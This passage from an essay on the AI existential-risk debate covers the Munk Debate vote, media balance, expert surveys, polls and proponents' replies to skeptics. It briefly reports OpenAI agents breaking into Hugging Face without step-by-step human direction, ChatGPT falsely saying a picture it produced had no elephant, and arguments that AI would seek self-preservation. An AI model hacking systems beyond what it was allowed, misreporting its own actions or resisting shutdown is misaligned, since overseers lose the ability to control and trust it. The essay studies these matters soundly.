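Von Wendt, who calls himself heavily biased, thought LeCun and Mitchell had mostly offered rules of thumb, such as that people have always feared new technology and things have turned out well. But in a discussion of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that Tegmark had used a rule of thumb too when he talked about how powerful weapons have become. Past technologies are reasonable evidence for both sides, but weak evidence on whether AI differs from them in a way that matters. Bengio claimed that it does, because no earlier technology could think for itself.

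The podcasters Tim Scarfe and David Foster made a stronger criticism. According to MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, they found the panelists' arguments largely speculative. They objected especially to Tegmark's claim that AI has an unparalleled "blast radius", and thought he gave no credible mechanism by which AI would cause human extinction.

Byrnes answered demands of this kind with an analogy. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth, nobody could produce a tested model of how the aliens would wipe us out, but it would be foolish to call the chance negligible. The analogy rebuts anyone who treats the lack of a model as proof of safety, but it is a weaker reason for alarm, because the astronomers can already see the ships, while superhuman AI was still a forecast in 2023. Mitchell was entitled to ask for evidence that it was coming. Her point about agency would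 have been harder to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person typing in each step. Even then, Scarfe and Foster could still object that hacking a company falls far short of killing everyone.

The post *Munk Debate on AI* (2025) takes LeCun's side more seriously than von Wendt did. It suggests that testing and improving AI step by step may be the most realistic way to make it safer. Its author wished that LeCun's partner had also thought advanced AI could easily be made safe. Mitchell instead argued against "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI", so the audience heard less of the case that safety is achievable and more of the case that the question was premature.

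### The vote

At the start, 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 33% against it. Griffiths asked whether they might change their minds, and 92% said yes, which he called a possible record for the series.

The voting system broke down at the end of the evening. Griffiths asked for a show of hands but couldn't see a clear majority. Figures of 61% and 39% flashed on the screen without explanation, and some viewers of the recording took them for the result. The organizers later asked people to vote again by email and published a final tally on the debate's web page.

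| Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| Figures shown on screen at the end | 61% | 39% |
| Final tally, including the email vote | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing and lists the side against the resolution as the winner. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a four-point swing, as the debate page apparently did at first. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, if support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the published figures would be 67% and 64%, which are three points apart, but the actual drop of 3.8 points would round to four.

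### What did the vote measure?

A three-point swing is small enough to have several explanations unrelated to who argued better. Nobody has published how many people answered the email. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would be about four points.

The people who answered the email may not have been a random sample. If nobody changed their mind, but 57% of skeptics and only 50% of the resolution's supporters answered, every 1,000 people would produce 188 votes against and 335 for, which is 64% support. A slightly higher response rate among skeptics could have produced the whole swing.

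Scoring by the swing also favors whichever side starts with fewer votes, because the other side has more supporters to lose. If the teams were equally persuasive, each winning over 9% of the other's supporters, then of every 100 people, about 6 of the 67 in favor would move to the skeptics and about 3 of the 33 skeptics would move the other way. That would leave support at 64%, the published figure.

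Six days later, the organizers made the opposite mistake when they reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions (Munk Debates, 2023). Three points is the difference between the shares of the audience that moved in each direction. If 20% had turned against the resolution and 17% had switched to supporting it, the swing would still be three points, although more than a third of the audience had changed sides. So we can't tell from the swing whether the 92% who said they were open to persuasion meant it.

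Even a real change of vote can be hard to interpret. One reader of von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points and Tegmark attacked straw men, but he came away slightly more worried because he already knew the skeptics' arguments, while some of Bengio's were new to him. Others might have changed their vote because of the speakers' tone. Von Wendt speculated that Mitchell's dismissiveness made LeCun look like a moderate, and a reader replied that most people would have taken it for confidence.

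The organizers could have learned more by giving everyone a numbered ballot and reporting how many people voted each time and how many switched in each direction. They could also have asked again after a few months, because changes of opinion often fade.

The audience was also unusual, because its members had bought tickets to hear scientists argue about AI, just over three weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Their votes show that many people interested enough to attend took the danger seriously, and that two able skeptics probably didn't talk most of them out of it in one evening. The votes are weak evidence of what Canadians in general think, which national polls measure much better, and they are no evidence of whether the resolution is true.

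### Where LeCun and Mitchell have gone since

The debate didn't lead the speakers to agree. About a year later, Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that he had taken part in many more debates with his friend LeCun, and that their views on some of the issues were still very different.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, but he has kept the position he took in Toronto. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expected human-level AI within five to ten years, from systems that learn abstract representations of the world instead of predicting text. He wanted these systems to pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails, and he compared the remaining risk to that of flying. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quotes him in September 2026 still calling language models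 "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

LeCun made one checkable forecast before the debate, telling Griffiths that language models of the ChatGPT type would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that are easier to control. With less than two years left, the leading AI systems are still language models, though they now do much more reasoning and planning than GPT-4 did. If they keep improving, companies will be using them instead of the safer design he had in mind, and engineers will have to make safe the kind of system LeCun himself called intrinsically unsafe.

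Mitchell has continued to warn the public about hype. In a public lecture at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, she described asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It produced a picture with an elephant and replied that there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot had passed her request to a separate image generator and had no access to the picture. The example shows why people shouldn't take a chatbot's word for what it has done. Unreliable reports from AI about its own actions are also one of the main worries of people who fear that AI will get out of control.

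## Did famous skeptics offset famous warnings in the media and with the public?

Most people hear about the danger of AI from news stories, in which journalists often quote somebody famous who is worried and then somebody who isn't. In January 2015 Bill Gates told Reddit users that he was concerned about superintelligence. The BBC's report also quoted Eric Horvitz, a head of research at Gates's company, Microsoft, who did not think people would lose control of AI. A month earlier, the BBC had followed Stephen Hawking's warning with a calmer forecast from the chatbot maker Rollo Carpenter.

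The practice continued in 2023. In *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Taylor (2023) reported for Fortune that 42% of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. She included warnings from Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but gave roughly as much space to Yann LeCun, who called the idea "preposterously ridiculous", as to those five together. The headline also contrasted him with the worried executives, although 58% of those surveyed said they were "not worried".

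After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, some outlets gave the warnings much more prominence. Zeteo's headline advertised nine experts warning that AI could kill us "very soon". The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) named and quoted Coxon, Evan Hubinger and David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. It also gave the other side a section, but attributed its arguments to unnamed "optimists".

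Famous skeptics were easy to find elsewhere that autumn. In a New York Times column discussed in Singal's *Will AI Kill You?*, the computer scientist and podcaster Cal Newport wrote that the apocalyptic tone of some AI leaders reflected how rationalists always talk about AI, and contrasted them with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replied that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose alarm, because his company sells the chips.

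All the skeptics named in these stories came from computing. Steven Pinker, Ted Chiang and Tyler Cowen reached the public mainly through their own essays, books and interviews, where no editor had to include someone warning about AI. If quoting skeptics alongside people who warn about AI has reassured anyone, LeCun probably contributed more to that than these three did.

### Who gets quoted?

Several researchers have systematically studied media coverage of AI, but no published study seems to measure what share of it went to people who warned of extinction and what share went to skeptics.

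Tech Policy Press's *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67% of the people quoted in New York Times AI coverage worked in the commercial technology industry. The rest came from government, universities and all other sectors. The Times tended to treat industry insiders as experts on what a technology could do, and to present experts from outside the industry as skeptics or contrarians. These figures don't show which view of extinction risk got more space, because a Meta scientist who dismisses the danger and an Anthropic researcher who fears it would both count as industry. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* likewise concludes from earlier research that industry sources tend to lead the coverage.

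The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The analysis found that reporting on AI was more critical than people had assumed. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared how often news outlets in six countries covered different kinds of AI risk. Socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most emphasis, so coverage of extinction had not crowded them out.

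British coverage of extinction from AI grew enormously in 2023. A University of Nottingham blog post reported that a news database search on June 8 found more than 2,000 articles mentioning both AI and "existential risk". That count shows how common the phrase had become, but not who was using it. For the master's dissertation *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horvathova closely read British articles from important moments in the debate to identify the main voices. Close reading can reveal how a journalist presents a speaker, but a small selection of articles can't reliably show what share of the coverage each speaker received.

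Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype framing artificial intelligence in the US elite news media*, came closer by examining how an article's sources relate to its tone. Researchers could use the same method to measure pairing by drawing a random sample of stories about extinction, recording each speaker's profession and view, and counting the words given to each.

### When is balance false?

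False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion favors one. The best-known example comes from climate reporting. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a random sample of 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They classified each article by how much attention it gave to the view that people were contributing to the warming and how much it gave to the view that natural changes alone explained it.

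About 53% of the articles gave both explanations roughly equal attention. Another 35% covered both but emphasized the human contribution, and only 6% presented the human contribution alone. By then, most climate scientists had accepted that people were contributing. Each article may have treated its speakers fairly, but someone who read many of them would have thought scientists were evenly split.

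To apply this idea to AI, we need to know how researchers' opinions are divided. The best source is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the survey, reports that the organizers invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues. About 10% responded. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% in 2023. The average was about 18%.

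Whether a story that splits its space equally misrepresents these researchers depends on what its speakers are arguing about.

| Claim about the risk | Researchers who agree | Effect of giving each side half the space |
|---|---|---|
| It is at least 10% | 51% | Matches the survey |
| It is at least 25% | 26% | Overstates support for the warners |
| Catastrophe is more likely than not | No more than 26% | Overstates support for the warners |

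A journalist who pairs "AI will probably kill us" with "the danger is imaginary" leaves out the researchers in between, including the quarter who put the risk at 10% or more but below 25%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk by 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, while others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak. Another group said nobody knows enough to give an estimate, and journalists tend to leave out this view when they quote only one person from each side.

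Reporters can also blur what the experts are estimating. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites Hinton's view that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone is not unreasonable. It then presents as less alarming an estimate by more than 270 experts, who gave a 10% chance that AI would cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if people add no safeguards. Both estimates are 10%, but the second includes cases where AI causes large financial losses and no deaths.

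### How far can we trust the survey?

The response rate was 10%, so a small difference in who answered could change the result substantially. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, their true share would be about a third rather than a half. Portfolio notes a different possible bias, which is that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the organizers took names.

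Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round of the survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Asking busy researchers for the probability of extinction may make them take it more seriously. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the 2023 survey worded the question in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The results are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one wording, but all four versions asked about extinction or something similar, so this doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection.

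An open-ended question produced very different results. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of researchers named existential risk when they could write down any concern. More named malicious use (11%) or misinformation (9%). These results are compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century and still worry more about fraud this year.

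The climate comparison is therefore only partly useful. Climate scientists broadly agreed on an explanation for temperatures they had already measured. AI researchers disagree about a future event and have no tested method for estimating its probability. A journalist can fairly quote both sides, but should say where most researchers stand on the particular claim.

### Two complaints about expertise

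People who worry about AI complain that newspapers treat a famous psychologist or novelist as the equal of someone who builds AI systems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives this complaint some support. It surveyed AI experts and found that many knew little about basic AI safety ideas, and that those who knew least were also the least concerned. If unfamiliarity with these ideas makes AI researchers too calm, it could do the same to a psychologist. But people already worried about AI are more likely to read about safety, so the survey can't show that knowledge causes concern.

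Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes nearly the opposite complaint. Philip Ball quotes her in Prospect lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball writes that people from the industry are believed uncritically whether they praise AI or fear it, while journalists ignore its critics or put them in what Bender calls the "sceptics box". The presenter Victoria Derbyshire replied "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton discussed the odds of extinction on the BBC.

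The New York Times figures support Bender on who gets quoted. The coverage of Coxon's resignation also supports her, because he was a junior researcher whose claims, as Ball points out, were not new. Journalists had a good reason to report that someone had quit his job over the danger, but they should still have asked how he knew about it.

Insiders who speak to the press are not a random sample either. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with twelve current or former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. The nonprofit that made the series acknowledged that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more willing to appear, and that safety team members were overrepresented.

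Both complaints may be justified. A bestselling author can get a column because of fame, and an AI company's employee can get an interview because of inside knowledge. A less famous academic who studies how people use AI has neither advantage.

### What did pollsters ask?

In a 2023 poll, 76% of American voters said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Later polls used different questions, and the results varied accordingly.

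The October 2025 figures below come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey for Yahoo News. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll for the magazine The Argument. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico, starting five days after Coxon's resignation.

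| Date | People asked, all in the US | Subject of the question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely | SmarterArticles |
| May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
| September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Blaze Media |

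These figures don't show that fear halved by June 2026 and then doubled by September, because someone can see a moderate risk of extinction without thinking it likely. Kommersant's *Politico* added up the three answers from September and reported that 63% of Americans saw a real risk. Without the people who called the risk moderate, the total is 37%. To measure a trend, pollsters would have to repeat the same question. A Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 American adults in April 2023 would be a good one to repeat, because it asked separately about extinction within 10 and 50 years.

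Some survey questions are also easy to agree with. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on these risks, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". A person could agree while expecting the safeguards to work, or while thinking of harms like unemployment.

The polls show that famous skeptics haven't persuaded most Americans that the danger is negligible. But arguments from Pinker and LeCun may have kept public concern lower than it would otherwise be, and the polls don't show whether they did.

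Fear of extinction also seems to have little effect on most voters' priorities. Only 6% of the people in Jain's poll listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, and only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. A skeptic might claim some credit for AI's low ranking, but voters could also have been thinking about rent and healthcare. Another reason may be that people find chatbots useful. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used them found them at least somewhat helpful.

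The public can now also ask AI for an estimate of the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models' answers probably reflect both published surveys of researchers and the choices developers made in training, so a chatbot's estimate may not be independent of the researchers' estimates.

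### Does hearing both sides cancel a warning?

Experiments on other subjects suggest that quoting an expert on each side can make a field seem more divided. In a study published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler gave participants a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Participants who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement among the experts, even on issues where the count showed a strong consensus. By analogy, one LeCun quotation might make a story's readers underestimate how many researchers see some risk, even if the story also gives the survey results.

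Trust in the speaker can matter too, at least for a while. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles with identical arguments attributed to different sources. An article about atomic submarines was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, trusted sources produced a net change of opinion in about 23% of cases and distrusted ones in about 7%. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Oppenheimer was an expert as well as a celebrity, so the experiment doesn't isolate fame. But in the AI-labeling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, telling people that a message came from a human expert rather than an AI model made no detectable difference.

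The closest evidence on AI risk itself comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed attendees of a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

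In the Harvard study, newcomers became more worried even though they also heard another side. At the Munk Debate, the audience's vote moved slightly toward the skeptics. Both audiences chose to attend, and the Harvard study had no comparison group that heard only the talk or only a skeptic, so we can't tell how much the second speaker reduced the talk's effect.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

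Many skeptics worry more that warnings draw attention away from present harms than that they are false. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about extinction, the benefits of AI, or present harms such as bias, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

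The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after extinction headlines than in the control group. If those headlines distracted people from present harms, the numbers for those harms should be negative.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
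| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the two increases for existential harm and the 0.18 increase for present harms were clearly significant. The one negative result narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in June.

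This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. People in every group were more concerned about AI's ability to cause present harms than its ability to cause extinction. But they rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about the other. They also answered right after reading the headlines, and months of alarming coverage might have a different effect.

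People may believe a warning and still not act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, famous skeptics need not be the reason the public hasn't acted.

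### How could anyone measure a famous skeptic's effect?

No known study isolates the effect of famous skeptics on opinions about AI risk. An experiment would have to assign people at random to read different versions of one article:

- a famous person's warning followed by neutral text;
- the same warning followed by a famous skeptic's reply;
- the same warning and reply, with the reply attributed to an unknown academic.

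If people who read the famous skeptic's reply were less worried than people who read the neutral text, the reply would have offset some of the warning's effect. If they were also less worried than people who read the same reply from an unknown academic, the skeptic's fame would have made the reply more persuasive. Another group that read no article would show how much the warning had worried people.

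The experiment would need to be large. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (*s* ÷ *e*)² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, where *s* is the standard deviation of people's answers and *e* is the size of the effect. Suppose *s* is 1 point on a five-point scale. Detecting a warning that raises concern by 0.25 points, as in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, would take about 256 people per group. Detecting a reply that cancels half of that increase would take about 1,000 per group. If half of the reply's effect came from the skeptic's fame, detecting that part would take about 4,100 per group.

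Researchers would also need to contact people again months later to see whether the effect had lasted, and even then they would have tested only one article. Nobody can observe whether more people would have feared AI since 2014 without Pinker's books.

### Officials and editors

A famous skeptic with little effect on public opinion could still matter a great deal by persuading a few editors or ministers. In 2023, skeptics seem to have done better with editors than with ministers. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk had reached discussions in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held an international AI safety summit that November. Meanwhile, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, the *Washington Post* published an article that called the danger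 "purely hypothetical".

Talk of extinction is also more plausible as a distraction for governments than for survey respondents, since time a minister spends on it can't go to problems such as biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open whether such talk affects funding, institutional agendas or regulators' attention.

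*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this argument into steps. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment in AI, and the extra hype would have to draw attention away from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Researchers could test whether officials were distracted by comparing the number of hearings, staff and grants devoted to each kind of risk before and after 2023.

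By September 2026, officials were responding to the warnings differently. Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence until a federal regulator set safety rules, and California's governor had signed laws on independent checks of AI systems. President Trump opposed a ban because he wanted America to lead the AI race. The Los Angeles Times reported that some industry leaders who were less worried about extinction had ties to the White House and made a similar argument against slowing down. Their argument depends on what rival countries would do, unlike those of Pinker, Chiang or Searle, which concern whether a machine would want to harm us.

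## How did AI safety proponents answer, and who changed their mind?

People who take AI existential risk seriously have listed the skeptics' worst arguments, corrected a survey, checked footnotes and brought both sides together to argue for eight weeks. They fixed some errors but rarely changed a skeptic's mind. Skeptics who did become more worried usually said that progress in AI itself had persuaded them.

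### Russell's catalogue

Stuart Russell, who debated Pinker in 2020, had already collected the skeptics' arguments in a chapter of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He put the worst ones under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" and attributed them only to "well-known AI researchers". One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but haven't taken over the world. Another was that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have.

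In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the chapter, Russell also answers more serious dismissals. Some skeptics say that superintelligence will never exist. A report from AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford, said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell compared this to cancer biologists announcing they had always known there would never be a cure. He also often recalls that on September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is possible, but experts have also correctly called some things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

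Others say that the danger is too distant to matter. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. When to start depends on how long the work takes and when the danger arrives. If making superintelligence safe takes 30 years and it arrives in 50, the work has to start within 20. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and know what they have to deflect. In 2019 nobody knew what kind of AI system they would have to make safe, so some early work was likely to be wasted.

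A third dismissal is that people who warn about AI are ignorant of it or hostile to it. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, compared Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell answered that Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, had raised concerns too, and that nobody accuses nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity. His answer rebuts the charge, but well-informed people can still be wrong about the danger.

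Scott Alexander called this chapter the highlight of the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020). He admired how Russell tested an argument by applying it to an easier case. For example, chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so Kevin Kelly's argument against a single scale of intelligence would imply that people aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Alexander thought the book's main achievement was making superintelligence sound normal, and he could imagine his mother reading it and nodding along.

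A catalogue like this is less useful for judging the skeptics' best arguments, because its author chooses what goes in. Russell wrote that he had yet to see a reasonable objection. He ended the chapter with Alexander's joke that skeptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to work on the problem without panic or bans, and differ only in which part they emphasize. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a ban on superintelligence, so the joke is out of date.

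### What did Etzioni's survey show?

In 2016 Etzioni wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that most experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He had asked fellows of a leading AI association when they thought AI would reach superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10–25 years | 7.5% |
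| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he could count 92.5% of the fellows as unworried.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni's survey had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni counted him among the people who saw no danger. They wrote that the same reasoning would lead us to ignore climate change. They added that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

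Nick Bostrom had asked about the danger in an earlier survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity on balance, or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell were right that asking about the danger was better, but only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied, and "bad on balance" includes outcomes much milder than extinction.

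The reply to Etzioni was one of the most successful answers to a skeptic. He apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not change his view of the risk. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, called Etzioni's response constructive.

Etzioni later said in advance what would worry him, which few skeptics have done. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists his warning signs that human-level AI was near, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that pass limited language tests, such as working out what "it" refers to in an ambiguous sentence. Language models have since passed tests of that kind, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. These signs bear on premise 1, that AI may come to exceed humans at the tasks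 that confer power, but provide little evidence about whether developers can control what they build.

### Three replies to Pinker

Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, replied to Pinker by checking his sources. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (Torres, 2018) goes through part of *Enlightenment Now* almost sentence by sentence.

Pinker had quoted Eric Zencey, whom he called an engineer, as saying that "there is seduction in apocalyptic thinking", because living in the last days makes a person's life feel important. Pinker took the line from a *Reason* magazine article that gave no source. Torres traced it to a 1988 essay and wrote to Zencey, who was in fact a political economist. Zencey said the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", and that too many people used it to suggest he doubted an ecological catastrophe.

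Pinker should have found the original, but his mistake is smaller than it appears. According to Torres's own summary of the essay, Zencey describes how he once looked forward to an "apocalyptic redemption" that would replace industrial society. Zencey was writing about an attraction he had felt himself, which is close to what Pinker used the line to show.

The Y2K example is more damaging. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and people feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Pinker judged the threat barely more serious than a sidewalk prophet's sign. He cited a short *New York Times* article but reported only the part that supported his view. Torres quotes the article as saying that a lot of the fear was overblown but that "there were also legitimate concerns". It adds that work on Y2K helped the financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of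 September 11, 2001.

Torres gave readers good reason to check Pinker's footnotes. But neither example concerns AI, and a careless footnote about Y2K doesn't weaken Pinker's argument about machines and the desire for power.

Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, answered Pinker's *Popular Science* extract in a 2019 video. Pinker was still making much the same argument in 2026.

The journalist Robert Wright answered Pinker differently in *The God Test*, published in June 2026, in a chapter titled "Enlightenment Now" after Pinker's book. According to Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026), a review on an investor's blog, Wright thinks Pinker relies too much on teaching people to spot fallacies. Wright argues that people already spot fallacies easily when they want to, as when an opponent commits one, but miss their own because of desires such as loyalty to a group. He therefore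 recommends the Buddhist kind of enlightenment, and says meditation has helped him see his own motives.

This reply concerns premise 5, because people who distrust each other will struggle to correct a dangerous system in time. It doesn't address Pinker's claims about machines, and the reviewer notes that Wright avoids the question of whether we are doomed. Wright does want new forms of international governance (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*). But the reviewer, who has meditated for about 20 years, found the advice underwhelming for a book about creating something like God, and expected it to change few minds.

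### The proponents' own faults

Wright's point about loyalty applies as much to people who fear AI as to people who don't, and allies of those who fear it have criticized them for overstatement, among other faults. Alexander complained that Russell described present-day dangers such as deepfakes (convincing fake videos) in terrifying language and mentioned the reassuring evidence only in a clause. This complaint has held up poorly. Alexander wrote in 2020 that deepfakes had done nothing worse than help a few teenagers make pornography. That was already seriously harmful to the victims, and in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues.

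A clearer example is the claim in Russell's article that a machine will acquire aims such as self-preservation as subgoals of "any objective we do build in". Bostrom had claimed this only for many agents in many situations, and Russell's stronger version is easy for skeptics to attack.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, reacted similarly to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that he called the book deeply flawed but agreed that AI might go rogue and that nobody has solved the alignment problem.

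In 2018, Freitas-Groff thought hyperbole was becoming less common. Proponents had once argued that even a tiny risk deserved attention because so much was at stake, but by then they usually argued that the risk was not that small. When he suggested spreading more awareness of the danger, AI safety researchers objected strongly because they feared exaggeration. He was also discouraged to see some of them turn against Pinker's work in general, since he thought much of it supported their own aims.

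MIRI conceded to a critic that a lot of "low-grade futurism" uses one word in two senses. For example, someone might argue that a thermostat has a goal and that anything with a goal resists interference, so a thermostat resists interference. "Goal" means something much weaker in the first claim than in the second. MIRI denied that Bostrom made this kind of mistake, and thought the debate would hardly change if people stopped using vague phrases such as "general intelligence".

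Many AI experts don't know the vocabulary of AI safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. A third said the same of the alignment problem. Someone who uses these terms in a newspaper can't expect the public to understand them.

Some proponents also attack skeptics' motives, though they dislike it when skeptics do the same. Russell objected to Etzioni's "classic ad hominem argument", but in the same article he suspected that "tribalism" was behind the AI100 report's dismissal of superintelligence. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described factions on every side of the AI debate that tout their own positions "without acknowledging alternatives", and it treated the debate as partly a contest for power.

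The least concerned experts in the survey knew the least about AI safety, so proponents may be tempted to assume that skeptics haven't read the literature. But the most concerned experts knew slightly less than others about machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance. A better test is to have skeptics read the literature and see whether they change their minds.

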